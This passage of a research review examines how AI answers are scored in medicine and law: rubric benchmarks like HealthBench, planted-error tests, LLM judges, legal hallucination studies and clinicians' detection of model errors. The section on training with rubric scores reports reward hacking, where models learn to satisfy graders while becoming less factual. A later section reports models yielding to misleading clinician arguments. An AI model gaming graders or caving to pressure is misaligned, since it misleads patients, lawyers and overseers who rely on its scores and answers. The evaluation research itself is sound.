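| Lists warning signs that need urgent care | +8 | +8 | +8 | +8 |
| Suggests paracetamol or ibuprofen | +5 | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Explains that the dose depends on weight | +4 | 0 | 0 | +4 |
| Recommends fluids | +3 | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Recommends aspirin | −8 | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| **Score** | 20 possible | 16/20 = 0.80 | 8/20 = 0.40 | 20/20 = 1.00 |

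The rubric scores answer B well because its author anticipated that an answer might recommend aspirin. Answer C could poison the child, but it gets a perfect score because the rubric requires an explanation of dosing without stating the correct dose.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, is the best-known benchmark of this kind. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. It contains about 5,000 conversations about health. The 262 physicians who wrote the conversations and their rubrics represent 26 specialties and 60 countries. Each criterion in a rubric is worth between −10 and 10 points. About 86 per cent of the criteria apply to a single conversation. The rest come from a set of 34 general criteria, each applied to a conversation if at least two-thirds of the clinicians consulted thought it relevant. An LLM judge (a language model that grades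 another model's answers) checks the answer against each criterion separately. The standard judge is OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

HealthBench consists largely of conversations with patients. HealthBench Professional has 525 tasks for clinicians, based on real queries from 190 physicians in more than 50 countries. The tasks cover advice on a patient's care, writing and documentation, and searching for evidence. Physicians again wrote the rubrics, but these are much shorter, averaging about two criteria per task compared with 11 in Farrow and colleagues' sample of HealthBench. OpenAI grades the answers with GPT-5.4.

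Farrow and colleagues tested models on 500 HealthBench questions. OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, scored 0.61; Kimi K3, a recent open model, scored 0.53; and OpenBioLLM-70B, an older open model tuned for medicine, scored 0.19. Length may explain part of the ranking, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. The median answer was 492 tokens (words or parts of words) for o3, 266 for Kimi K3 and 204 for OpenBioLLM-70B.

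### Scores that take account of harm

A dangerous answer can still get a high total score, so some researchers score harm separately. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a study from Kenya, six family physicians rated each answer from 1 to 5 in eleven areas, with separate ratings for how likely the answer was to cause harm, how severe that harm would be and whether critical information was missing. An answer with the worst rating for severity and a perfect 5 in the other ten areas would still average 4.6, so the separate ratings are useful only if the people choosing a model look at them individually.

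NOHARM, a benchmark by Wu, Haredasht and colleagues (2025), separates harmful acts from harmful omissions. In the fever example, recommending aspirin would be a harmful act, while failing to list the warning signs would be a harmful omission. The two need different remedies, because a warning system that searches answers for unsafe drugs could catch the aspirin but would not flag an answer that never told the parent when to go to hospital. A test that counted only harmful acts would also favour vague answers.

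### Errors that rubric scores miss

Farrow and colleagues tested whether a rubric score falls when an answer contains a medical error. They compared pairs of answers, one correct and one containing an error, and measured how often the rubric ranked them properly:

AUROC = (1/N) Σ [ 1(S(a⁺) > S(a⁻)) + ½ · 1(S(a⁺) = S(a⁻)) ]

N is the number of pairs. S(a⁺) is the score of the correct answer and S(a⁻) the score of the one with the error. The expression 1(...) equals 1 if the condition in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Each pair therefore adds one point to the sum when the correct answer scores higher, half a point for a tie and nothing when the wrong answer scores higher. If the correct answer scores higher in five of ten pairs, ties in four and scores lower in one, the paired AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

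One study began with 490 pairs from MedHallu, a benchmark that gives a correct and a false answer to each medical question. With a general rubric of 12 criteria, such as whether the response is medically accurate, how well the scores separated correct answers from false ones depended heavily on the grader. The AUROC was 0.58 with the small model Qwen3-14B and 0.79 with GPT-4.1. With rubrics of about 29 criteria written for each question, it rose to 0.79 and 0.83, respectively. A grader can check an answer for a fact stated in the rubric even if it couldn't supply that fact itself.

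On the hardest pairs, the detailed rubrics achieved an AUROC of 0.792 with GPT-4.1. When the researchers removed every criterion that checked a specific fact, the AUROC fell to 0.662 and ties rose from 3.6 to 39 per cent. Part of this drop may reflect the shorter rubric, because fact-checking criteria made up 79 per cent of the original. Comparing individual criteria gives better evidence that fact-checking criteria help tell answers apart. When at least one of the two answers met a criterion, a fact-checking criterion was about twice as likely as any other kind to separate them. MedHallu also favoured the detailed rubrics, because the software that wrote them had seen the research abstract from which the correct answer came.

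#### How the researchers planted errors

For the main experiment, they took answers that o3 had written for HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, a regularly updated benchmark based on clinical cases from the internet. They then planted one error in a copy of each answer and left the rest as it was. This took four steps:

1. Two models checked which of 13 types of error would fit the answer. A dosage error, for example, requires an answer that mentions a medicine. Both models had to agree.
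2. Another model edited the answer to introduce the error, without reference to the rubric.
3. A program checked that the edit was within set limits. A dosage error could change no more than six tokens.
4. An LLM judge checked that the intended error was present, that it could plausibly affect diagnosis or management, and that the text still read naturally. If an edit failed a check, the model had one more attempt before the researchers discarded it.

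Twelve reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) then examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80.3 per cent of the 234 reviews, they said the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. The two reviewers agreed on 69.2 per cent of the pairs. Most disagreements concerned errors that add false confidence or unnecessary caution, such as an invented study that supports a true statement.

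The table compares the reviewers' opinions with the effect of each type of error on the HealthBench score. The middle column is based on only 18 reviews per type of error.

| Type of error | Reviews that saw a possible change to diagnosis or management | Pairs in which the error lowered the score |
|---|---|---|
| Under-triage: advises waiting when the patient needs care | 100% | 72.8% |
| Treatment error: contradicts medical evidence | 94% | 60.5% |
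| Missed contraindication: suggests a treatment unsafe for this patient | 94% | 56.7% |
| Over-triage: urges emergency care for a minor problem | 72% | 46.6% |
| Omission: leaves out a critical step or safeguard | 94% | 33.6% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 31.3% |
| Overgeneralisation: applies a finding too broadly | 67% | 20.3% |
| Dosage error: right treatment, wrong dose or schedule | 100% | 19.9% |
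| Additional diagnosis: adds one without support | 72% | 19.0% |
| Evidence fabrication: cites a fictional study, statistic or guideline | 50% | 18.8% |
| Overconfidence: presents a doubtful conclusion as certain | 67% | 17.8% |
| Threshold error: right action, wrong cut-off for taking it | 100% | 15.8% |
| Failure to seek information: doesn't ask for facts or tests it needs | 56% | 0% (only 6 pairs) |

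Every reviewer who saw a dosage or threshold error thought that it could change the patient's care, yet these errors lowered the score in a fifth of pairs or fewer. The overall results were no better:

| Benchmark | Pairs | Score fell | Score unchanged | Score rose | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
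| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

The main reason is that about two-thirds of the altered HealthBench answers had no question-specific criterion covering the fact that changed. The share without one was 24 per cent for under-triage, 72 per cent for dosage errors, 88 per cent for threshold errors and 95 per cent for fabricated evidence. A doctor writing a rubric about chest pain will naturally include a criterion on calling an ambulance, but nobody can list every study that a model might invent.

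Adding more criteria does not solve this. Questions with longer rubrics had fewer ties, but the extra differences in score went in both directions, so the AUROC did not improve. Some of these differences were noise, since 13 per cent of the HealthBench pairs changed category when the same grader scored them again. Other graders did not remove the problem either. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the original and altered answers the same score for 51.6 per cent of a similar set of HealthBench pairs. GLM 5.2 did so for 42.0 per cent, but it also scored the altered answer higher for 17.2 per cent.

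Errors were harder to detect in answers from better models. An injected error lowered the score in 46.7 per cent of pairs when OpenBioLLM-70B had written the answer, and in 30.8 per cent when o3 had written it. The length of o3's answers explained somewhat less than half of this difference, and the rest is unexplained.

These errors were planted, and real ones may be easier or harder to detect. The original answers may also have contained mistakes. HealthBench may still be useful for comparing models, since it clearly separated OpenBioLLM-70B from o3. But the experiment shows that a hospital cannot take a high score as evidence that a model's doses are right.

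#### Two attempts at a remedy

Farrow and colleagues first turned the 13 types of error into negative criteria and added them to the grader's list. The grader then detected 90.6 per cent of the fabricated evidence and 86.4 per cent of the over-triage, but only 30.8 per cent of the dosage errors, 16.7 per cent of the threshold errors and 2.2 per cent of the omissions. The figure for fabricated evidence is misleading, because the grader also rejected real studies. When the researchers replaced invented studies with real ones from after 2024, it called 29 of 30 fictional, often because of their dates. It also called 8 of 10 real studies from before 2024 fictional. It seems to have reacted to unfamiliar citations, whether or not the studies existed.

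The other remedy was retrieval. The grader split each answer into about 32 separate claims, searched Google for each one and checked whether the results supported it. The test covered 380 HealthBench pairs in which the rubric had given both answers the same score. The planted error appeared among the claims in 88.7 per cent of pairs, and the grader marked it as unsupported in 87.5 per cent of those, so the check caught about 78 per cent of the errors that the rubric had missed. It worked particularly well for fabricated evidence and dosage errors.

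However, the grader also marked the original wording as unsupported in 55.3 per cent of pairs. Nobody checked how many of these were real mistakes by o3 and how many were false alarms. If most were false alarms, doctors would have to read through many correct statements to find each error. The check also cannot find omissions, which leave no claim to look up. The researchers suggest searching a medical library instead of the general web. They could not afford to test a more thorough system that split each answer into about 170 claims.

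### Language models as judges

LLM judges are popular because doctors' time is expensive. In a study in Rwanda, *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, researchers paid senior doctors about $9 for each answer they rated. At that rate, having doctors rate one model's answers to all of HealthBench once would cost about $46,000. But an LLM judge may not rate answers the same way as the doctors it replaces.

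Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) found in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* that an LLM judge can come close to matching physicians' classifications. At the Mayo Clinic, they studied an assistant that answers patients' questions before and after surgery. Between March and August 2026, 112 patients had 1,285 exchanges with it. Two physicians independently sorted each exchange into one of four categories and resolved any disagreements, with help from a third if necessary. If the assistant was meant to answer the question, they decided whether its answer was accurate, relevant and safe. For other questions, such as those about insurance, they decided whether it had properly declined or redirected the patient. The judge followed the same steps and used the same categories.

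The judge agreed with the physicians on 1,196 exchanges, or 93.1 per cent. Some agreement would occur by chance, because most exchanges fell into one category. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the physicians and the judge used each category. With pₒ = 0.931 and pₑ = 0.531, kappa is 0.85. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

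The physicians considered 357 of the 1,285 responses incorrect, including incomplete answers and failures to answer. The judge accepted 35 of these, about one in ten. It also rejected 50 responses that the physicians had accepted, half of them for not addressing the patient's precise question. Overall agreement weights every error equally, so it does not show whether the 35 included the dangerous ones.

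*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, also from Rwanda, reported much less encouraging results. It compared several LLM judges with clinicians who rated answers to questions from community health workers. According to Collaco and colleagues, the best judge matched the clinicians on only four of 11 criteria, and no judge recognised any of the demographic bias in the answers. The judges gave higher ratings to longer answers, while the clinicians tended to prefer answers written by other people. The judges also did worse in Kinyarwanda, the national language, than in English. Combining several judges into a jury helped only slightly.

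Several differences between the studies help explain this. Collaco and colleagues gave their judge a narrow task with explicit rules, worked examples and passages from the clinic's approved guidance. They refined its instructions on 132 simulated exchanges until its decisions resembled the physicians', then kept them unchanged for the real test. The Rwandan judges had to assess many qualities of an answer, some of them hard to define. *Artificial Authority*, a 2026 review that shares several authors with the Mayo study, concludes that judges come closest to clinicians on observable properties. They do less well on matters such as harm and empathy, on which clinicians themselves disagree.

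The human standard also differed. At the Mayo Clinic, the judge had to match a verdict that physicians had agreed on after discussion. In Rwanda, the clinicians agreed with one another less than the models did. A judge cannot closely match clinicians who disagree with one another, so some of its apparent failure may come from their inconsistency. That would not explain the result on demographic bias, where every judge failed completely.

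The better result also calls for caution because the Mayo assistant and its judge both ran on Google's gemini-2.5-flash, so they may make the same mistakes. The judge had access to a separate collection of approved guidance, which reduces this risk, but some of that material may have overlapped with the assistant's. Collaco and colleagues recommend using such a judge to screen large numbers of exchanges and send doubtful ones to a physician. Their data support this use at their own clinic, where the judge would have let about one in ten incorrect responses pass without further review. A clinic with another assistant, or with patients who speak another language, would have to repeat the comparison with its own doctors.

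### Training on rubric scores

Developers also use rubrics to train models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Farrow and colleagues cite two projects, OpenRubrics and RubricHub, that improved models' HealthBench results in this way. Because HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, these gains show that the models learned to meet such criteria, but not that they make fewer errors of the kinds the criteria don't cover.

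*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026), which Farrow and colleagues also cite, reports that training on rubric scores can make answers more complete but less factual. The fever example suggests how this could happen. Answer C scored higher than answer A because it covered one more topic and lost no points for its false dose. Training on that rubric would make answers like C more common. A judge that prefers longer answers, as the Rwandan judges did, would strengthen this effect.

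A developer could subtract points for statements that a retrieval check does not support. If the check were as crude as the one Farrow and colleagues tested, the model might lose points for true statements that the search did not confirm, and learn to leave them out. Its answers would then contain fewer hallucinations but more omissions.

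## How legal answers are scored

Whether a legal answer is correct depends on the jurisdiction and the date. In spring 2024, researchers asked a legal research tool whether the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals region that includes Texas, allowed a ban on gun purchases by people under domestic violence restraining orders. The tool answered yes. The researchers marked this wrong because the region's appeals court had held the federal ban on possession unconstitutional in 2023. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2024, so the same answer would now be right. A legal answer key therefore needs to specify both jurisdiction and date, and someone has to keep it current.

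Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues (2025) write in *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* that in law, as in healthcare, even the most appropriate course of action may fail, so it is hard to judge the quality of a service even afterwards. Whether a client wins or loses does not reliably show whether the advice was good. The facts of a new case also rarely match those of earlier ones exactly, so a lawyer must decide how much weight to give each precedent.

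Competent lawyers often answer the same legal question differently. *A rapid evidence review of evaluation techniques for large language models* (Kelsall, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Ma and colleagues asked mid-level and senior lawyers to find conflicting clauses in contracts. The lawyers identified 43 conflicts, but only two of them had similar annotations. If one lawyer's annotations had been the answer key, most of the others would have failed. A model's answer that differs from such a key may be wrong, or it may be one that another good lawyer would give.

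### Correctness and groundedness

Lawyers also need to know which sources support an answer, since a court will want authority for it. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, therefore scored correctness and groundedness separately. An answer is correct if it is factually accurate and relevant. For correct answers, the grader then assesses groundedness by checking whether the key statements cite legal sources that support them. The table applies these criteria to one of their examples, whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage.

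| Answer | Correctness | Groundedness | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which recognised the right | Correct | Grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning | Correct | Misgrounded | Hallucination |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No, with or without a citation | Incorrect | Not scored | Hallucination |
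| "I cannot answer that question" | Refusal | Not scored | Incomplete |

The second answer would do little harm to someone who only wanted to know whether they could marry, but a lawyer who copied it into a brief would be citing an irrelevant case to a judge. The fourth row also combines two risks. If a wrong "no" came with a citation to *Obergefell*, a reader who opened the case would discover the mistake, but without a citation the reader would have no source to check.

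Computer scientists usually call an answer grounded if it follows the documents that the system retrieved, whatever their quality. Magesh and colleagues also required the documents to be good legal authority. Lexis+ AI, a research tool from the legal publisher LexisNexis, described a California rule that allowed police to search a car for a driver's identification, and cited *People v. Lopez*. The case is real and discusses the rule, so the answer would pass a check that the citation exists, but the decision overturned the rule.

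The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not choose questions after seeing which ones the tools failed. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as the author of an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The team pasted each question into the tools by hand between March and May 2024 and graded the answers themselves. A fourth person, working only from the written criteria, then labelled 48 of the answers and agreed with the original label on 85.4 per cent of them (Cohen's kappa 0.77). Agreement was much higher than Ma and colleagues found, probably because most of these questions had an answer that a grader could look up.

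| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | over 17% |

With 202 questions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the hallucination rate is about 12 to 23 per cent for Lexis+ AI and 27 to 40 per cent for the Westlaw tool. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, hallucinated on 43 per cent of questions. Retrieval probably explains much of the difference, but the researchers had also told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have made it less likely to decline questions it could not answer.

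Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the last column only because it rarely gave a complete answer. It searches a library of practice guides instead of cases and statutes, so it often found nothing relevant. Among complete answers, hallucinations made up about 21 per cent for Lexis+ AI, 44 per cent for the Westlaw tool and nearly half for Ask Practical Law AI.

Length also affects this score, because a single false statement makes the whole answer a hallucination. If each statement independently has a 2 per cent chance of being false, an answer with 10 statements fails 18 per cent of the time and one with 16 fails 28 per cent of the time. The Westlaw tool's answers averaged 350 words and those of Lexis+ AI 219, so length may account for part of the gap between their scores. Medical rubrics, by contrast, tend to favour longer answers.

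The three final labels do not separate minor errors from serious ones, unlike the doctors' ratings of clinical notes, which marked some errors as "major". A wrong date and a reversed Supreme Court holding each count as one hallucination. Some errors were certainly serious. For example, the Westlaw tool stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do.

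Magesh and colleagues compared each tool's answers with the documents it had retrieved to find out why the tools failed. Poor retrieval contributed to 47 per cent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20 per cent of the Westlaw tool's. Reasoning errors contributed to 61 per cent of the Westlaw tool's hallucinations, often because it misread a relevant case. For instance, it wrote that a court had recognised players' property rights in the online game Second Life, when the court was only describing what the game's owner had announced. Lawyers at the time therefore needed above all to check whether Lexis+ AI had found the right sources and whether the Westlaw tool had described its sources correctly.

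### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI instead of Westlaw AI-Assisted Research because Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access to the Westlaw tool three times. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports that critics called the comparison unfair, and that Thomson Reuters said Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for this kind of research. Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker asked the Westlaw tool why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, one of the questions Ask Practical Law AI had failed. The Westlaw tool correctly replied that she had not dissented.

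The objection was fair. Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the researchers added the Westlaw tool in June. It gave about twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI but hallucinated almost twice as often.

Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90 per cent accuracy, more than double the study's figure, as Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) notes. Mike Dahn, who ran Westlaw's product management, wrote in a company post that two lawyers had graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a more senior lawyer had settled disagreements. The procedure is sensible, but the post gives only the overall result, without the questions or graded answers, and it comes from the company that sells the product.

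Dahn suggested that the study used types of question that Westlaw customers rarely or never ask. This may explain some of the gap, since the researchers deliberately chose difficult questions. Magesh and colleagues do not claim that their rates apply to everyday use, and note that only the vendors know what lawyers usually ask. They wanted to test whether retrieval had solved the problem, as vendors had suggested in their marketing. The results give Dahn's explanation only limited support. The strangest questions were those with a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels. Accuracy was highest on these, partly because the graders also credited refusals that mentioned finding no relevant sources. Hallucination rates remained high on ordinary research questions.

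LexisNexis objected that the researchers had defined hallucination too broadly. Its chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawNext that they had taken a wider view of the term than the company did, and that the company's own analysis had found a much lower rate. LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", which means that each link leads to a real document. A tool could meet that standard by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer, even when the case was irrelevant.

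In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis disputed the study's hallucination rate but used its first version to advertise an accuracy rate more than three times that of Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI. The advertisement compared a general research tool with a tool that searches practice guides. Both companies' figures come from interested parties, even when the underlying test was independent.

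The products have since changed. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool in late April 2024, before the study appeared, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the results with caution because they concern older versions. The rates are now poor evidence about what either company sells. A law firm could still apply the two-part test to a current tool, using questions from its own practice.

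### Classification and automatic scores

Grading open answers by hand is slow and expensive, so many researchers use tasks with short answers that a program can compare with a key. The best-known example is LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks published by Guha and colleagues in 2023, although people still have to grade some of its longer answers. Most of its tasks ask the model to analyse a text, such as a contract clause, or spot a legal issue in it. LegalBench can show whether a model understands a clause it is given, but most of its tasks do not test whether the model can find the right law, as the research tools in Magesh and colleagues' study had to.

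Accuracy can be misleading on these tasks when the thing a lawyer is looking for is rare. Suppose a company is buying another and wants to find every clause that lets a supplier cancel if the ownership changes. The contracts contain 100 clauses, 10 of them of this kind. A model flags 12 clauses and is right about 8. It has made 4 false alarms and missed 2 clauses, so it has classified 94 of the 100 correctly. Researchers usually report three other scores as well:

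- Precision is the share of flagged clauses that are relevant: 8/12 = 0.67.
- Recall is the share of relevant clauses that the model flagged: 8/10 = 0.80.
- F1 combines them: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73.

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but recall matters more in contract review. A lawyer can dismiss a false alarm in a minute, whereas a buyer could lose its most important supplier because of a missed clause.

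Even a simple question is harder to score when the model answers in its own words. Kelsall and colleagues cite a study by Hamdani and colleagues in which precision was 35 per cent when answers had to match the answer key exactly and 81.2 per cent when a program accepted close matches. Ammar and colleagues tested predictions of rulings in Saudi commercial cases and found that the word-matching scores BLEU and ROUGE were low for predictions that human readers considered right.

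Some researchers have adapted automatic scores to law. Liu and colleagues' Legal Text Score gives more weight to important legal terms and allows other words to vary. This could help detect a summary that confuses two legal terms, but it may also give higher scores to technical language that a tenant facing eviction would not understand. Tripathi and colleagues' Legal Safety Score combines F1 with a fairness score, which measures whether the model gives consistent answers when a person's caste, religion or gender changes. It uses a harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low. With equal weights, an F1 of 0.9 and a fairness score of 0.3 would give 0.45, compared with 0.60 for an ordinary average.

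### Rubrics and comparisons with lawyers

For open-ended work such as a memo, experts can write a rubric, as doctors did for HealthBench. The data company Scale AI uses this approach in its benchmark PRBench. For a question like Deysel's, a legal rubric could award points for stating the deadline and subtract points for encouraging a late claim. It would miss the same things as a medical rubric. A legal rubric also goes out of date when a court overrules a case it lists, and it can turn one lawyer's view of a disputed point into the only acceptable answer.

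In the Vals legal AI reports, lawyers and AI products do the same tasks, and graders score the answers without knowing who produced them. The 17 per cent hallucination rate in Magesh and colleagues' study is alarming, but the study has no human baseline, so readers cannot tell how that rate compares with how often a junior lawyer misreads cases under time pressure.

Independent tests also require access to the products. LexisNexis's terms of service prohibited automated queries at the time of the 2024 study, and Thomson Reuters allowed access to its main tool only after a critical result had appeared. A vendor that decides who tests its product, and when, has some influence over the published scores even if the graders are independent.

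### How studies turn legal work into tasks

Kelsall and colleagues reviewed 140 papers on language models in law, published from March 2023 onwards, to see how researchers turned legal work into tasks a model could do. In 44 per cent of the papers, the task was analysing documents and judgments. In 31 per cent it was answering legal questions, and in 17 per cent it was predicting the outcome of cases. F1 was the most common metric, used in about 41 per cent of the papers.

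The reviewers argue that this translation loses too much. Almost all the studies that predicted judgments treated the task as classification, typically between two verdicts such as guilty and not guilty, and only a quarter also asked the model to reason. Few studies of any kind offered "unclear" as an answer, so a model had to give a definite verdict even when the law was ambiguous. Kelsall and colleagues think the available metrics encourage this, because researchers choose tasks that F1 can score.

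They also criticize the studies more broadly for neglecting the institutions in which people would use the models. For example, firms have their own rules on confidentiality, and a model that sends clients' documents to an outside company may be unusable however well it scores. Lawyers also use knowledge that nobody has written down. At a meeting with the reviewers, legal professionals said that clients often ask how severe a particular judge is or what strategies the other side's lawyer tends to use.

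Members of the public may also use a system in ways researchers do not expect. When Hagan asked laypeople to try Bard, a chatbot Google has since replaced, those unfamiliar with such systems typed search-engine phrases like "Tenant rights" or "Evicted by landlord" and got poor answers. A benchmark with carefully written questions would have overstated how much help these people received.

This criticism is persuasive for judgment prediction, because a judge has to explain a verdict and has little use for one without reasons. It is weaker for narrow jobs such as finding clauses in a contract, where classification is close to what the lawyer wants. Kelsall and colleagues accept that benchmarks can first filter out models that lack basic competence. They recommend that researchers then test the remaining models with law firms and clients, and involve both from the start of a study.

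### What legal scores rarely measure

Adverse authority, meaning decisions that go against the client, is easy to miss in both research and scoring. Suppose a lawyer asks for cases in which a court extended a filing deadline. A tool cites three real cases and describes them accurately, but omits a fourth in which the same court refused an extension on similar facts. Magesh and colleagues counted a partly complete answer as correct if everything in it was true, so this answer could be labeled "accurate". A grader would have to research the law independently for every question to detect such omissions. The opposing lawyer will do that research and may present the fourth case in court.

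Scores also rarely cover what happens to the client. To measure that, a study would have to follow real disputes for months or years and compare them with similar ones in which nobody used the tool. Even then, the outcome would depend on the evidence, the judge and the opponent as well as the advice. Researchers could more easily measure intermediate results, such as whether a tenant filed the right form before the deadline.

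A model's reasoning is hard to score because a model can argue convincingly for a wrong answer or badly for a right one. Kelsall and colleagues describe a study by Luo and colleagues in which models judged whether online posts broke hate speech rules. The models classified the posts well, but when the researchers also asked for explanations, performance fell and hallucinations increased. The prompt was very simple, so better instructions might have helped. A test that scored only the yes-or-no answers would have missed this problem, which matters because a person whose post was removed would need the explanation to appeal.

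## How well clinicians catch a model's errors

Doctors who review a model's output protect patients only from the errors they notice and correct. The share of errors they catch is the detection rate. Benchmarks cannot measure it, because no doctor takes part in them. A few researchers have given clinicians output with known errors to see how many they miss. More often, researchers compare doctors who have a model with doctors who don't, which shows whether a model helps doctors overall but not how many of its errors they catch.

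### The steps of a review

To catch an error, a reviewer has to notice the statement, doubt it, check it and correct it. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which all four steps worked. A model wrote that a patient had a fever. The physician saw that the recorded temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F, and objected, and the model withdrew the claim. The check was easy because the temperature was in the case description.

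Omissions, such as the missing warfarin in Liao and colleagues' example, are the hardest errors to notice because the doctor has to remember what should be there.

Whether a clinician doubts a model's statement depends on how plausible it looks, as with AI co-clinician's invented examination findings, and on the clinician's own state. Veeva's *Automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning*, a registry entry for one of the trials below, lists conditions that can make doctors less critical of a model's output, including time pressure, fatigue late in a shift, financial incentives to work fast and a feeling that someone or something else is responsible.

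Checking a model's answer can take a doctor seconds or hours. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026), a physician's newsletter, describes three levels of checking. The first is to confirm that a cited study exists and contains the claim, which is quick. The second is to confirm that the model has interpreted the study correctly, which takes longer because the study may have excluded patients like the doctor's own. The third is to judge whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits the patient. A doctor who does all three has repeated most of the work, and Ashoo asks why anyone would then use the model.

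Finally, a doctor may correctly reject a diagnosis without knowing the right one, and asking the model to try again is an unreliable way to find it. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) argued with models in simulated conversations and found that some changed their answers easily and others hardly at all. Misleading arguments could still sway models that otherwise resisted pressure. A model that changes its answer when challenged may therefore be replacing a correct one.

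The detection rate is the product of the success rates at each step. In a hypothetical case where a reviewer succeeds at each step 80 per cent of the time, given success at the one before, the detection rate is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. A perfect tool for checking sources would raise it only to 51 per cent, because the reviewer would still overlook some errors, trust others and fail to correct a few. The example shows why links to sources can't make review reliable on their own.

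### Tests with known errors

The most direct measurement comes from a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026, in which junior clinicians read medical information written by GPT-4o in simulated encounters. Ashoo reports that they detected 15.8 per cent of the hallucinations and that 13 per cent of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the stakes for the patient were higher. Experienced doctors might find more, and newer models may make different mistakes from GPT-4o's. But a hospital that relies on junior staff to read drafts can't assume that they will find most of the errors, or that they will be more alert when the stakes are higher.

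Qazi and colleagues tested whether errors in a model's advice make doctors' own answers worse (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, NEJM AI, April 2026). The 44 physicians in the trial, all from Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with conventional resources and optional advice from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted a clinically significant error in the advice on three of the cases, while the other half received advice without errors.

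| | Advice without errors | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points for reasoning and 18.3 points for the first-choice diagnosis. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT. These averages include the physicians who didn't, so the effect on those who read its advice was probably larger.

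Physicians being misled may not explain the whole gap, because the comparison group had correct advice and no group worked without a model. A physician who ignored a wrong suggestion and then failed to solve a hard case alone would lower the score of the group given wrong advice without having been misled. The trial shows that physicians do worse with wrong advice than with correct advice, but it can't show how much worse they do than with no advice.

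Ashoo takes the result to mean that AI training made no difference. The design doesn't support this either, because every participant had taken the course. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that training did not prevent the effect in this group, but that untrained physicians might have done even worse.

A trial with novice medical students did include a group without AI explanations. Solan (2026), in *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students*, reports that misleading explanations significantly reduced diagnostic accuracy compared with that group, while correct ones brought no significant improvement.

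Experience gives some protection, though the best evidence comes from imaging. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent, and very experienced readers' from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the ratings. Even so, very experienced radiologists followed many wrong suggestions that they would probably have rejected if they had thought of them themselves.

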